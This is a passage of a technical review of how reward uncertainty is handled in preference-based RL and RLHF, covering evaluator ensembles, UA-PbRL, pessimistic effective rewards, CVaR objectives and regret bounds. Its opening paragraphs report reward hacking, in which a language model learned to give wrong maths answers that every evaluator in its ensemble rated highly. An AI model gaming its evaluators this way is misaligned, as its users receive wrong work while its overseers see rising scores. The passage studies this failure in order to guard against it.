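Neither averaging nor a penalty for disagreement helps with an error that every model makes. If all five models score option B too high by another 4 points, its mean rises to 10 but its standard deviation is still 6. If all five give 9 to a trip whose true value is −6, the penalty is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point geometrically, showing that disagreement reflects the errors specific to each model but not the error they share.

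Suppose each model's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average of *n* models then has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

while the expected variance between the models is *v*(1 − ρ). With five models and ρ = 0.5, the average has an error variance of 0.6*v*, and the models show a variance of 0.5*v*. At ρ = 0.9 the error variance rises to 0.92*v*, but the visible disagreement falls to 0.1*v*. The ensemble looks more certain as it becomes less reliable.

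Reward models trained on the same labels share the labellers' systematic mistakes. In language-model work, they often share a pretrained network too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining seed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that differences introduced earlier in training help more, but that reward hacking remained possible wherever the members had similar errors.

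With more training, a model can also learn to exploit errors that all members of an ensemble share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgements of several evaluator models. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell, while the reward from the ensemble kept rising. The evaluators differed from one another, but the model apparently learned to give wrong answers that all of them rated highly.

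One way to make members differ is to give them different data. Barla and colleagues split the preferences into separate subsets and train a policy directly on each, without a reward model. Leaving aside a correction for zero points, they then give each answer the lowest probability that any policy assigns to it and rescale the results to sum to 1. For example:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
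|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second policy | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Neither policy prefers answer 1, but the combination does, because both consider it fairly good.

For problems with finitely many prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Without pessimism, comparable guarantees require data that cover every policy the method could choose. But each extra subset leaves less data for each policy, so the best number of subsets is the smallest that still ensures pessimism. Splitting the data also does not correct a bias that all the labellers share.

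### Confidence intervals

A single model can also supply a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives a confidence interval for each answer's reward. It multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by an estimate of the labeller's reliability, which is negative for a labeller who tends to choose the worse answer.

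The cautious rule generates several answers and picks the one with the highest lower bound on its reward. The expected gap in reward between this answer and the best choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* labels, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If those features leave out something important, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true reward.

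*RewardUQ* (2026) offers a common framework for such methods, in which a reward model predicts a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each option. If the bounds are 4 and 6 for option A and 3 and 9 for option B, then B's lead is between −3 and 5. The probability that a labeller prefers B is therefore between 5% and 99%, a range that is almost useless for predicting the choice.

The bounds also need to be calibrated, meaning they contain the true value as often as they are supposed to. A designer can check this on comparisons kept out of training, but the result may not hold in situations unlike any in the data.

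### Wins and losses as evidence

Xu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) propose Uncertainty-Aware PbRL (UA-PbRL), which builds uncertainty into the reward model using the number of times each trajectory has been compared. These counts can be very uneven. In one of their small test datasets, a tenth of the segments appeared in three comparisons or fewer, while one appeared in 1,277.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting handles rare trajectories badly. If a trajectory has never lost a comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite, whether it has won once or ten times. UA-PbRL avoids this with a prior, a distribution that describes plausible rewards before any comparisons are observed.

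The method first makes all the trajectory rewards sum to zero. The probability that a trajectory with reward *r* beats an average one is then

$$\phi = \frac{e^r}{e^r+1}.$$

The prior on φ is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to $\phi^{a-1}(1-\phi)^{b-1}$, where Xu and colleagues write α and β for *a* and *b*. Converting the density from φ to *r* multiplies it by φ(1 − φ), which gives $\phi^{a}(1-\phi)^{b}$. This is exactly the probability of *a* wins and *b* losses against an average trajectory, so the prior acts as a set of imaginary comparisons.

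The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the set of rewards that is most probable given both the prior and the real comparisons. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times trajectory *i* beat trajectory *j*, it maximises

$$\prod_{i,j}\left(\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}\right)^{w_{ij}} \prod_i \phi_i^{a_i}(1-\phi_i)^{b_i}.$$

UA-PbRL finds the maximum by repeating the update

$$r_i \leftarrow \log \frac{\dfrac{a_i}{e^{r_i}+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\dfrac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}}{\dfrac{b_i}{e^{r_i}+1} + \sum_j \dfrac{w_{ji}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}}.$$

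If every reward starts at zero, every denominator inside the formula is 2, and the first update simplifies to

$$r_i = \log\frac{a_i + \text{wins}}{b_i + \text{losses}}.$$

With *a* = *b* = 1, a trajectory with one win and no losses gets log 2 = 0.69, and one with ten wins and no losses gets log 11 = 2.40. More evidence now produces a higher reward, and both rewards are finite. Later updates account for the strength of the opponents. Xu and colleagues prove that the process converges to the maximum from any starting point.

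This prior pulls the estimate for every rarely compared trajectory towards the average, from above or below, so it does not make the estimates pessimistic. A trajectory with one loss gets −0.69 and one with ten losses gets −2.40, so bad trajectories score higher when they have had few comparisons. Any caution has to come from the spread of the reward distribution.

### Counting the same comparisons twice

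Xu and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the same comparisons that appear in the first product of the MAP objective. In the simplest version, each win adds 1 to *a* and each loss adds 1 to *b*. If both start at 1, a trajectory with one win has *a* = 2 before the update, and the update then counts the win again. Its first reward is log 3 = 1.10 instead of log 2 = 0.69. With ten wins, the reward is log 21 = 3.04 instead of log 11 = 2.40.

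This counts the evidence twice. The first update is the same as setting *a* = *b* = 1 and entering every comparison in the dataset twice. For a trajectory with ten wins and ten losses against average opponents, the standard deviation of the reward falls from about 0.44 to 0.31 without any new labels, which is a flaw in a method meant to measure a shortage of evidence.

Statisticians often estimate a prior from the data, a practice called empirical Bayes. It works well when a few parameters describe a large population, because each item then has little influence on its own prior. In the counting version of UA-PbRL, each trajectory has its own *a* and *b*, so its comparisons alone determine its prior.

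The version for continuous tasks is easier to defend because a neural network predicts *a* and *b*, so similar trajectories can provide useful information about a trajectory with few comparisons. However, the trajectory's own comparisons are still used twice.

But the printed training objective for this network also has the wrong term for losses. A win adds log φ, and a loss subtracts log φ instead of adding log(1 − φ). For a trajectory with 100 wins and 100 losses, these terms cancel and leave the initial belief of *a* = *b* = 1, the same as for a trajectory that was never compared. The counting version would give *a* = *b* = 101.

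The learned prior still helped in practice. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with *a* = *b* = 1, one simulated robot spent about twice as long in a risky region. The replacement removed both the double counting and the borrowing between trajectories, so the test does not separate their effects.

### Where the reward distribution gets its spread

UA-PbRL's final reward model is generative, meaning it produces random samples of the reward. A neural network reads a trajectory and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step. During training, UA-PbRL samples the step rewards, adds them up, applies the MAP update *K* times to the total, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the original and updated totals. It later trains a policy to do well on the low end of the resulting return distribution.

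It is not clear that this procedure learns the right spread. Suppose a sampled total has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the update always arrives at the same value *T*. The expected loss is

$$(T-m)^2 + s^2,$$

which is lowest when *s* = 0. The convergence theorem implies that every sample does arrive at the same value if *K* is large enough. So with a fully converged update, training would remove the uncertainty that the model is supposed to represent.

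Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the samples stay apart because the updates stop after *K* rounds. They argue that the remaining variation reflects the uncertainty in the data, since *a* and *b* affect how quickly the samples come together. But even an unfinished update brings the samples closer. If each update halves the distance between them, fitting the network to the results halves the network's spread, and only about 3% of the original spread remains after five fits. The final spread therefore depends on both the labels and when training stops.

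The link between the spread and the number of comparisons can also fail. Suppose a trajectory's opponents all have a fixed reward of 2, and its own reward starts at either 0 or 1. After one update with the counting prior, the two results are 0.17 apart if the trajectory has one win and one loss, and slightly further apart, at 0.20, if it has 100 of each. Random variation in the opponents' rewards could restore some of the link, because it averages out over many opponents.

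In a small grid world, the learned reward distribution nonetheless had the intended pattern, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 on most of the safe route and about 0.08 in the risky area. When Xu and colleagues strengthened the labellers' preference for the risky route, the gap between the mean rewards grew but the spread stayed about the same.

However, danger and uncertainty rise together in this example because random movements in the risky area produced many different trajectories, so each one received fewer comparisons. A cautious agent would also avoid a safe route that people rarely use, since it too would have few comparisons. If a dangerous route had thousands of comparisons, its spread could be small, and the agent would have no warning.

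The method also does not represent disagreement between people, which the 2024 workshop version by Xu and colleagues treated as the source of the uncertainty. If people are evenly split over a trajectory, more labels only concentrate the counting prior more tightly around φ = 1/2.

### One formula for the effective reward

UA-PbRL and ensembles both produce a distribution of possible rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should replace that distribution in language-model training. Such training usually maximises reward minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. (Hahami and colleagues write β for κ.)

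For the pessimistic answer, they imagine an adversary who can replace the reward distribution *p* with a worse one, *Q*, but pays κ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\kappa}\right].$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\kappa}$ and rescales, which moves weight towards low rewards. The result is never above the mean and equals it only when the reward is certain. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is exactly

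$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa}.$$

Common ensemble rules are special cases. A very large κ gives the mean, and a κ close to zero gives the lowest score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean matches the normal case. The formulas give these values for option B, where A's effective reward is always 5:

| κ | Pessimistic formula | Normal approximation | Optimistic formula |
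|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.81 | 5.82 | 6.17 |
| 10 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 7.31 |
| 1 | −4.39 | −12.00 | 8.78 |

The pessimistic formula ranks A above B when κ is below about 21. At κ = 10, the normal approximation penalizes B too little, because B's scores are far from normal, with four high scores and a very low one. At κ = 1, the approximation gives −12, below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when κ is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and with five the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%.

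The optimistic column comes from a different derivation, which treats $e^{r/\kappa}$ as proportional to the probability that an action is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. This gives $\tilde r = \kappa \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\kappa}]$, which is never below the mean. Averaging the original training objective over the possible rewards instead is equivalent to using the mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. Uncertainty therefore does not lead to pessimism unless the designer chooses to guard against the worse possibilities.

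The formula also needs a reward distribution with a thin enough lower tail, because otherwise $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\kappa}]$ is infinite. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed cases. The distribution must also be calibrated. If all five models share an error, the formula treats their agreement as low uncertainty even though the reward is wrong.

Hahami and colleagues present the absence of an extra setting as an advantage, since κ is already part of training. For simplicity, they use the same value of κ to limit both the policy and the adversary, though they accept that the two values could differ. A designer who lowers κ to let the policy move further from the reference also makes the policy more pessimistic, which may not be what the task needs. The paper reports no experiments that would show whether this default works well.

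### Rewarding uncertainty

Some methods add a bonus for uncertainty instead of a penalty, so that the agent collects informative data. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, use one to teach a drone to fly loops. Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), describes the reward at each step by the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. For two clips with mean totals $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted probability of preferring the first is

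$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The more the models disagree, the closer this probability is to one half.

REC's standard deviations are not calibrated measures of uncertainty. A term in the loss keeps their average close to 0.05 to stop the models from becoming identical, so the designer sets the overall level. The calculation for a whole clip also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so a standard deviation of 0.05 per step gives 0.5 over 100 steps. If each model is consistently too high or too low, the correct figure is 5.

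For policy training, REC adds to the learned reward the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation. This bonus averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so in the earlier example, option B would score about 10.8 on average and option A would still score 5. REC also resets the worst-performing model before each round of reward training, which helps keep the ensemble diverse.

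Merk and colleagues added these parts one at a time and recorded the best reward in simulation, using 1,000 computer-generated labels:

| | Drone loops | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 | 931 |
| Standard preference learning | 239 | 719 |
| With REC's preference loss | 281 | 778 |
| With the uncertainty bonus as well | 154 | 829 |
| With resetting as well (full REC) | 382 | 815 |

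On the drone task, the full method reached 88% of the hand-written reward's result, compared with 55% for standard preference learning. Merk and colleagues list the bonus among the largest individual gains, but it lowered the drone's score until they added resetting. They did not test resetting without the bonus. Each result averages three training runs, and the drone scores varied widely between runs, so more runs could change the ranking.

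Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use uncertainty in planning. Their agent learns ensembles that predict rewards, the effects of actions and long-term value. It imagines many action sequences of length *H* and looks for the one with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r\sigma_{r,t} + \lambda_d\sigma_{d,t}\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q\sigma_{q,H}\big).$$

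Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat q$ the predicted value after the plan ends. The σ terms measure uncertainty about reward, the effects of actions (*d*) and value (*q*). The λ terms set the size of each bonus. The agent takes the plan's first action, then plans again. When the label budget runs out, a learned policy without these bonuses takes over.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged over training was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonuses or the optimistic choice of clips to label. That choice favours clips with high predicted rewards and high reward uncertainty. Removing only the bonus for reward uncertainty lowered the average to 75.5%, while removing only the bonus for uncertain action effects lowered it to 69.8% and removing only the optimistic choice of clips lowered it to 69.3%. Reward uncertainty may therefore be more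 useful for choosing which clips to label than for guiding exploration.

### When to be cautious and when to be curious

The right use of uncertainty depends on whether anyone will correct a mistake. Suppose option B's five scores are equally likely to be right, so its true reward is 9 with probability 80% and −6 with probability 20%. Option A's reward is certainly 5. Over 1,000 trips, the alternatives compare as follows:

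| | Expected gain over always choosing A | Result if B is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose B | 1,000 | −11,000 |
| Try B once, then choose the better option | 3,198 | −11 |

Trying B once is by far the best plan if a supervisor can label the trip and the agent can learn from it. If B is good, the agent gains 4 on every trip, and if B is bad, it loses 11 only once. A cautious agent would never try B, so it would never discover that B is probably better.

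After deployment, an agent usually receives no labels. If its reward model is wrong about B, the agent repeats the mistake on every trip, so the designer has to compare always choosing A with always choosing B. B still has the higher average, but many designers would reject a 20% chance of losing 11,000. The same reasoning applies to training on a fixed dataset, because there are no new labels to correct the model.

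Exploring to gather labels is useful only if the agent can survive its first mistake, and injuring someone even once to get a label is unacceptable. Merk and colleagues trained their drone in simulation before flying it, so this exploration did not involve real equipment. Nabail and colleagues mention unsafe environments as a reason to learn from fewer interactions, but their planner has no safety limit and actively seeks unfamiliar situations.

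A designer can give the agent a bonus for uncertain rewards while applying a stricter safety test to trips with uncertain costs. Suppose five cost models score a trip at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 13, and the budget is 5. The mean cost is 5, which just meets the budget, but the mean plus one standard deviation is 9. Requiring the second figure to stay within the budget would rule out this trip until better evidence about its cost is available.

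## Maximising reward in the worst cases

Pessimism about uncertain rewards does not guard against a route whose reward is well known but which goes badly in one run out of ten. For that, a designer can train the policy to do better in its worst episodes, usually by maximising the CVaR of the total reward instead of the mean.

Comparisons are better suited to maximising CVaR than to setting a safety limit. They don't fix the reward's zero point, but shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change how policies rank by CVaR. That ranking does depend on how far apart good and terrible outcomes are, which comparisons determine much less well than the order of outcomes.

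### The worst episodes or the worst steps

Static CVaR, the kind used so far, covers the returns of whole episodes. Nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR, works backwards from the end of the episode and gives each state the value

$$V_h(s) = r_h(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

where *s′* is the random next state and *a* is the policy's action. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the mean in place of the CVaR.

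Suppose a vehicle passes two junctions and has a 10% chance of losing 10 at each. It loses nothing in 81% of runs, 10 in 18% and 20 in 1%. The worst 10% of runs consists of the 1% with two losses and another 9% with one, so the static CVaR is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times (-10)}{0.1} = -11.$$

The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second junction. The worst 10% of outcomes there is the loss, so the value is −10. At the first junction the worst 10% is again the loss, with −10 still to come, so the total is −20. This is the value we would get if both accidents were certain, although they happen together in only one run in 100. With ten such junctions, the static CVaR is about −28, while the nested CVaR is −100, the result of ten accidents in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

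Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns that a run is going badly. Zhao and colleagues point out that two policies can have the same distribution of returns but different nested CVaRs. For example, suppose a trip loses 10 in 1% of runs. If a single event causes the loss, the static and nested CVaRs at the worst 10% are both −1. If the loss instead comes from an accident in heavy traffic, with a 10% chance of meeting the traffic and a 10% chance of an accident once there, the static CVaR is still −1 but the nested CVaR is −10. Labellers comparing finished trips would give the same answers in both cases, because the trips have the same scores in the same proportions.

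This makes nested CVaR awkward for robots. A controller may take 1,000 steps per episode, and if many of them involve some randomness, the nested value approaches that of the worst possible episode. Static CVaR is easier to interpret but makes planning harder.

### Why static CVaR needs a memory

Change the example so that the chance of losing 10 at the first junction is 5%. At the second junction the vehicle can take a detour that costs 2 for certain, or drive through with a 10% chance of losing 10. Driving through costs only 1 on average. The vehicle has four possible rules for the second junction:

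| Rule | Mean | Static CVaR, worst 10% | Nested CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | −2.5 | −7 | −7 |
| Always drive through | −1.5 | −10.5 | −15 |
| Drive through only after a loss | −2.45 | −6.5 | −11 |
| Drive through only if there was no loss | −1.55 | −11 | −11 |

The best rule for static CVaR is to drive through only after a loss. An episode with an early loss is already among the worst 10%, where only the average matters, so the vehicle takes the option with the better average. Without a loss, driving through could move a good episode into the worst 10%. The vehicle is at the same junction in both cases, so its position alone doesn't determine the right action.

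The vehicle becomes less careful after an accident, which may seem odd for a cautious agent. If it recalculated the CVaR from the second junction onwards, it would get −2 for the detour and −10 for driving through, and would abandon its plan. Static CVaR is therefore not time-consistent, although Xu and colleagues give time consistency as one reason for using CVaR. Nested CVaR is time-consistent, and the best rule under it is to take the detour every time.

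The agent doesn't need to remember the whole episode. For a total reward *R*, the CVaR formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-R)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold *b*, the best policy has the smallest expected shortfall below *b*. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) describes the standard way to find it. The agent includes the threshold in its state and subtracts each reward from it, so that $b_{h+1} = b_h - r_h$.

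In the example, the best starting threshold is −2. After a loss of 10, it rises to 8. The expected shortfall is then 10 for the detour and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9 for driving through, so the vehicle drives through. Without a loss, the threshold stays at −2 and the expected shortfall is 0 for the detour and 0.8 for driving through, so the vehicle takes the detour.

### UA-PbRL's policy rule

Xu and colleagues use this idea in UA-PbRL, the offline method that learns a distribution of rewards from comparisons. Its critic predicts the return of each action as a set of quantiles $\theta_\xi(s,a)$, where ξ runs from 0 to 1. The agent picks the action with the smallest average shortfall,

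$$a = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(q - \theta_\xi(s,a))_+\big], \qquad q_{\text{next}} = \frac{q - r}{\gamma}.$$

The threshold *q* starts at the α-quantile of the predicted return. Dividing by γ puts the threshold on the same scale as the critic's predictions at the next step, which are not yet discounted. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of −2 and a loss of 10 give a new threshold of (−2 + 10)/0.9 ≈ 8.9.

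The definition of CVaR that Xu and colleagues print does the opposite of this rule. It multiplies each trajectory's probability by a factor between 0 and 1/α, keeping the total probability at 1, and takes the supremum of the resulting average return, which puts all the weight on the best trajectories. In the first example, it gives 0, the average of the best 10% of runs, instead of −11. The supremum is correct for costs, but for rewards it should be an infimum, as in Ni and Lai. The error doesn't affect the policy rule, which is risk-averse because it penalises only returns below the threshold.

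The critic learns from recorded transitions. For each one, training draws a reward from the learned reward distribution, adds the discounted quantiles predicted for the next state and action to form a target, and compares the target with the current prediction. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the prediction settles where about 10% of the targets lie below it.

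CVaR does not stop the critic from overrating actions that nobody took in the recordings. UA-PbRL therefore adds a penalty from an earlier offline method, CODAC:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s}\log\sum_a e^{\theta_\xi(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\,\theta_\xi(s,a)\Big].$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over actions, and the other term is the average prediction for recorded actions. If the critic predicts 5 for the recorded action and 9 for an unrecorded one, the penalty is about 4. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the 9 and raising the 5, at every quantile level. A large λ keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour whatever the value of α, so λ and α control UA-PbRL's caution separately.

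The tail is less reliable than it looks because the critic combines each sampled reward with later returns as if their errors were independent, an assumption that REC also makes. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08 per step, this assumption puts the CVaR at the worst 10% about 0.44 below the mean over ten steps. If the reward model instead makes the same error across the whole area, the CVaR should be 1.4 below the mean, so UA-PbRL would be much less cautious than its α suggests.

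The critic, as printed, also takes only the state and action as inputs. In a longer task, a vehicle that has just lost 10 will later act differently from one that has not, so their future returns differ, but the critic predicts the same distribution for both. The convergence result that Xu and colleagues cite applies to a state that includes the threshold. After deployment, the agent has no true rewards to subtract from *q* and has to rely on its reward model, so any consistent error builds up in the threshold over the episode.

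Xu and colleagues tested the rule by replacing the CVaR objective with the mean and leaving the rest of UA-PbRL unchanged. Two simulated robots had to reach a target, and random disturbances made part of the map risky.

| | Mean return | Mean of worst 10% | Steps in risky area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mean objective | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Ant, CVaR objective | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| Swimmer, mean objective | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
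| Swimmer, CVaR objective | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

The CVaR objective improved the worst episodes by about 15% on both tasks and cut the time spent in the risky area by at least half, but it lowered the mean return by 7% for Ant and 13% for Swimmer. This is the trade-off a tail objective should produce, and it appeared on both robots despite the flaws above, though each figure comes from only four training runs.

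### How much data the tail needs

Theoretical work studies how fast an agent can learn such a policy while it collects comparisons, usually by bounding the agent's regret. Regret is the gap in CVaR between the best policy and the one the agent used, summed over *K* episodes. If it grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero.

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the first result of this kind, for maximising nested CVaR. An arbitrary policy produces one reference trajectory, and a labeller compares each later episode's trajectory with it. The link function must be known, and its slope must be at least *m* at every possible difference in total reward, because the labeller's answers carry no information where the function is flat.

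After each episode, the algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one, and every model of the environment that fits the observed transitions. It then runs the policy with the highest nested CVaR under the most favourable combination. The policy is therefore cautious about chance but optimistic about what the agent doesn't know, which is how it comes to explore. With *H* steps per episode and rewards of at most 1 per step, the regret is at most of order

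$$\sqrt{K H^3 \alpha^{-(H+1)}}\,\Big(\sqrt{H D_P} + \sqrt{D_R/m}\Big),$$

ignoring logarithms. $D_P$ and $D_R$ measure how rich the classes of possible environments and rewards are.

Because of the exponent of α, the factor is about 316,000 at α = 0.1 and *H* = 10, and reaching a given average regret takes 100 billion times as many episodes as at α = 1. A better algorithm could not avoid this in general. Chen and colleagues construct problems in which regret grows at least like $\sqrt{\alpha^{-(H-1)}K}$ even when the agent is given the reward. This happens because the nested value can depend on a sequence of events so rare that the agent would almost never observe it, as in the example of the ten junctions.

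Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, RA-PbRL, covers both nested and static CVaR. In each episode it runs two policies, and a labeller compares the resulting trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the whole trajectory, so it need not split into rewards for single steps. For example, it can include a bonus that depends on visiting two places on the same trip. To choose the two policies, the algorithm discards those that can no longer be optimal under any plausible reward and environment, then picks the remaining pair that might differ most in value.

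They criticise Chen and colleagues for working with step rewards, since many different step rewards produce the same totals. Their own lemma largely answers this criticism. If step rewards exist, every assignment with the same totals gives the same nested CVaR at the start, because a reward already earned passes through CVaR unchanged. They also object that a fixed reference trajectory makes regret grow linearly, but this is true only if the agent has to rerun the poor reference policy each time, since showing the labeller an old recording adds no regret.

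For static CVaR, RA-PbRL's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(S^2 A H^{3/2} + D\Big)\sqrt{K},$$

with *S* states, *A* actions and *D* trajectory features. The factor 1/α no longer grows with the length of the episode. The nested bound has 1/α too, but divides by the square root of the smallest probability with which any policy reaches a state it can reach at all. In a problem like the ten junctions that probability can be one in ten billion, so the exponential difficulty is still there under another name. The nested bound also understates the cost of learning the reward. Its reward term has no $\sqrt{K}$, apparently because the proof drops a factor of that size between two lines.

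Ni and Lai (September 2026) improve the static result and allow for dishonest labels. As in the work by Chen and colleagues, each episode brings one comparison with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each true answer and may flip up to *C* of them. If the agent knows how the environment behaves and the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

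where κ is the minimum slope of the link function. CVaR can multiply the weight of a single trajectory by up to 1/α, but the average weight is still 1. Ordinary label noise benefits from that average, whereas an adversary can aim its flips at the trajectories with the largest weights.

| Result | Objective | Factor on $\sqrt{K}$ from α | Value at α = 0.1, *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | nested | $\alpha^{-(H+1)/2}$ | 316,000 |
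| Zhao and colleagues | static | $1/\alpha$ | 10 |
| Ni and Lai, known environment | static | $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 3.2 |
| Ni and Lai, unknown environment | static | $1/\alpha$ | 10 |

The factor of 1/α reappears when the environment is unknown, and Ni and Lai give an example of why. If a run returns 0 with probability *p* ≤ α and 1 otherwise, its CVaR is 1 − *p*/α. With α = 0.1, if an agent estimates *p* as 0.05 when it is 0.06, its error is 0.01 for the mean and 0.1 for the CVaR.

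To limit the damage from flipped labels, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its reward estimate is uncertain, since one wrong label there could move the estimate a long way. It sets each weight before receiving the label. In a two-step test problem with 20 flips among 6,000 labels, this roughly halved the regret compared with equal weights, from about 5,400 to 2,650 when the environment was known. A version that made no allowance for flips sometimes had lower regret than either, but with enough flips its confidence sets no longer contained the true reward. Keeping the guarantee can therefore mean higher regret, and it requires the designer to supply an upper limit on the number of flips.

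None of this is close to a practical robot controller. The theorems assume the agent can find the exact best policy for any candidate reward and environment. RA-PbRL's policies depend on the full history, and even the small test problem used by Zhao and colleagues, with four states, three actions and six steps, has almost a million possible histories. They also tried the algorithm on a simulated running robot with 10,000 comparisons, but replaced the exact calculations with linear approximations and gradient descent, which the bounds don't cover.

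### Whose attitude to risk?

In all these methods the designer picks α, but the agent is supposed to learn what the labellers want, and they may be more or less cautious than α implies. *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, 2023) calls an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. The paper builds small grid worlds to test for this and applies them to the agent of Christiano and colleagues. One shortcoming it identifies is that preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the questions are asked.

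Labellers usually compare finished trajectories, whose outcomes are no longer uncertain. Suppose a slow trip scores 7 and all of 100 labellers prefer it to a crash. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this unanimous result has a probability of 51% if the crash scores 2 and practically 100% if it scores −30, so it is hard to distinguish the two scores from these labels.

The agent's behaviour depends entirely on which of the two scores it learns. A route with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance of a good trip averages 9.2 under one score and 6 under the other, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it to the slow trip only under the first. The same problem arises with CVaR. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, a route with a 1% chance of a crash has a CVaR of 9.2 or 6, depending on the score. The labellers were never asked how much risk they would accept, so fitting the score sets the agent's risk tolerance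 more or less by accident.

The obvious remedy is to ask people about gambles. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that the common methods for measuring a person's attitude to risk resemble the questions used in preference-based learning. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries this for a robot that moves among pedestrians. Each option in a comparison is an action with 50 simulated outcomes, some of which may include a collision.

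Tung and colleagues' learner assumes that people follow cumulative prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains and rare events get more weight than their probability. The weight on an event with probability *p* is $e^{-(-\ln p)^{g}}$, so with *g* = 0.69 a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.7%. The learner estimates these distortions together with the reward. When simulated users chose this way, it found clearly better actions than a learner that assumed they were maximising an average, but the simpler learner did better when users really were maximising an average. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary, and no people took part.

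Separating what people value from how they weigh probabilities requires comparing their answers to related questions. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain slow trip and a 10% chance of a crash, with a good trip otherwise. If they maximise their average score, they must also be indifferent between a 10% chance of a slow trip and a 1% chance of a crash, again with a good trip otherwise. Someone who gives extra weight to rare events will prefer the 10% chance of a slow trip. Both questions are needed because a low enough score for the crash could explain the answer to either one alone.

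A designer can also let the user choose α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model that takes α as an input, so it doesn't need retraining for each level of caution. During training, a second network predicts the tail threshold for each prompt and each α. The threshold falls when more than a fraction α of the sampled answers score below it and rises when fewer do. Adjusting the model's parameters according to α controlled risk more reliably than stating the desired level in the prompt. Letting users choose α assumes they know which value they want, but few people could say whether they care about the worst 5% of answers or the worst 20%.

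### Counting the same caution twice

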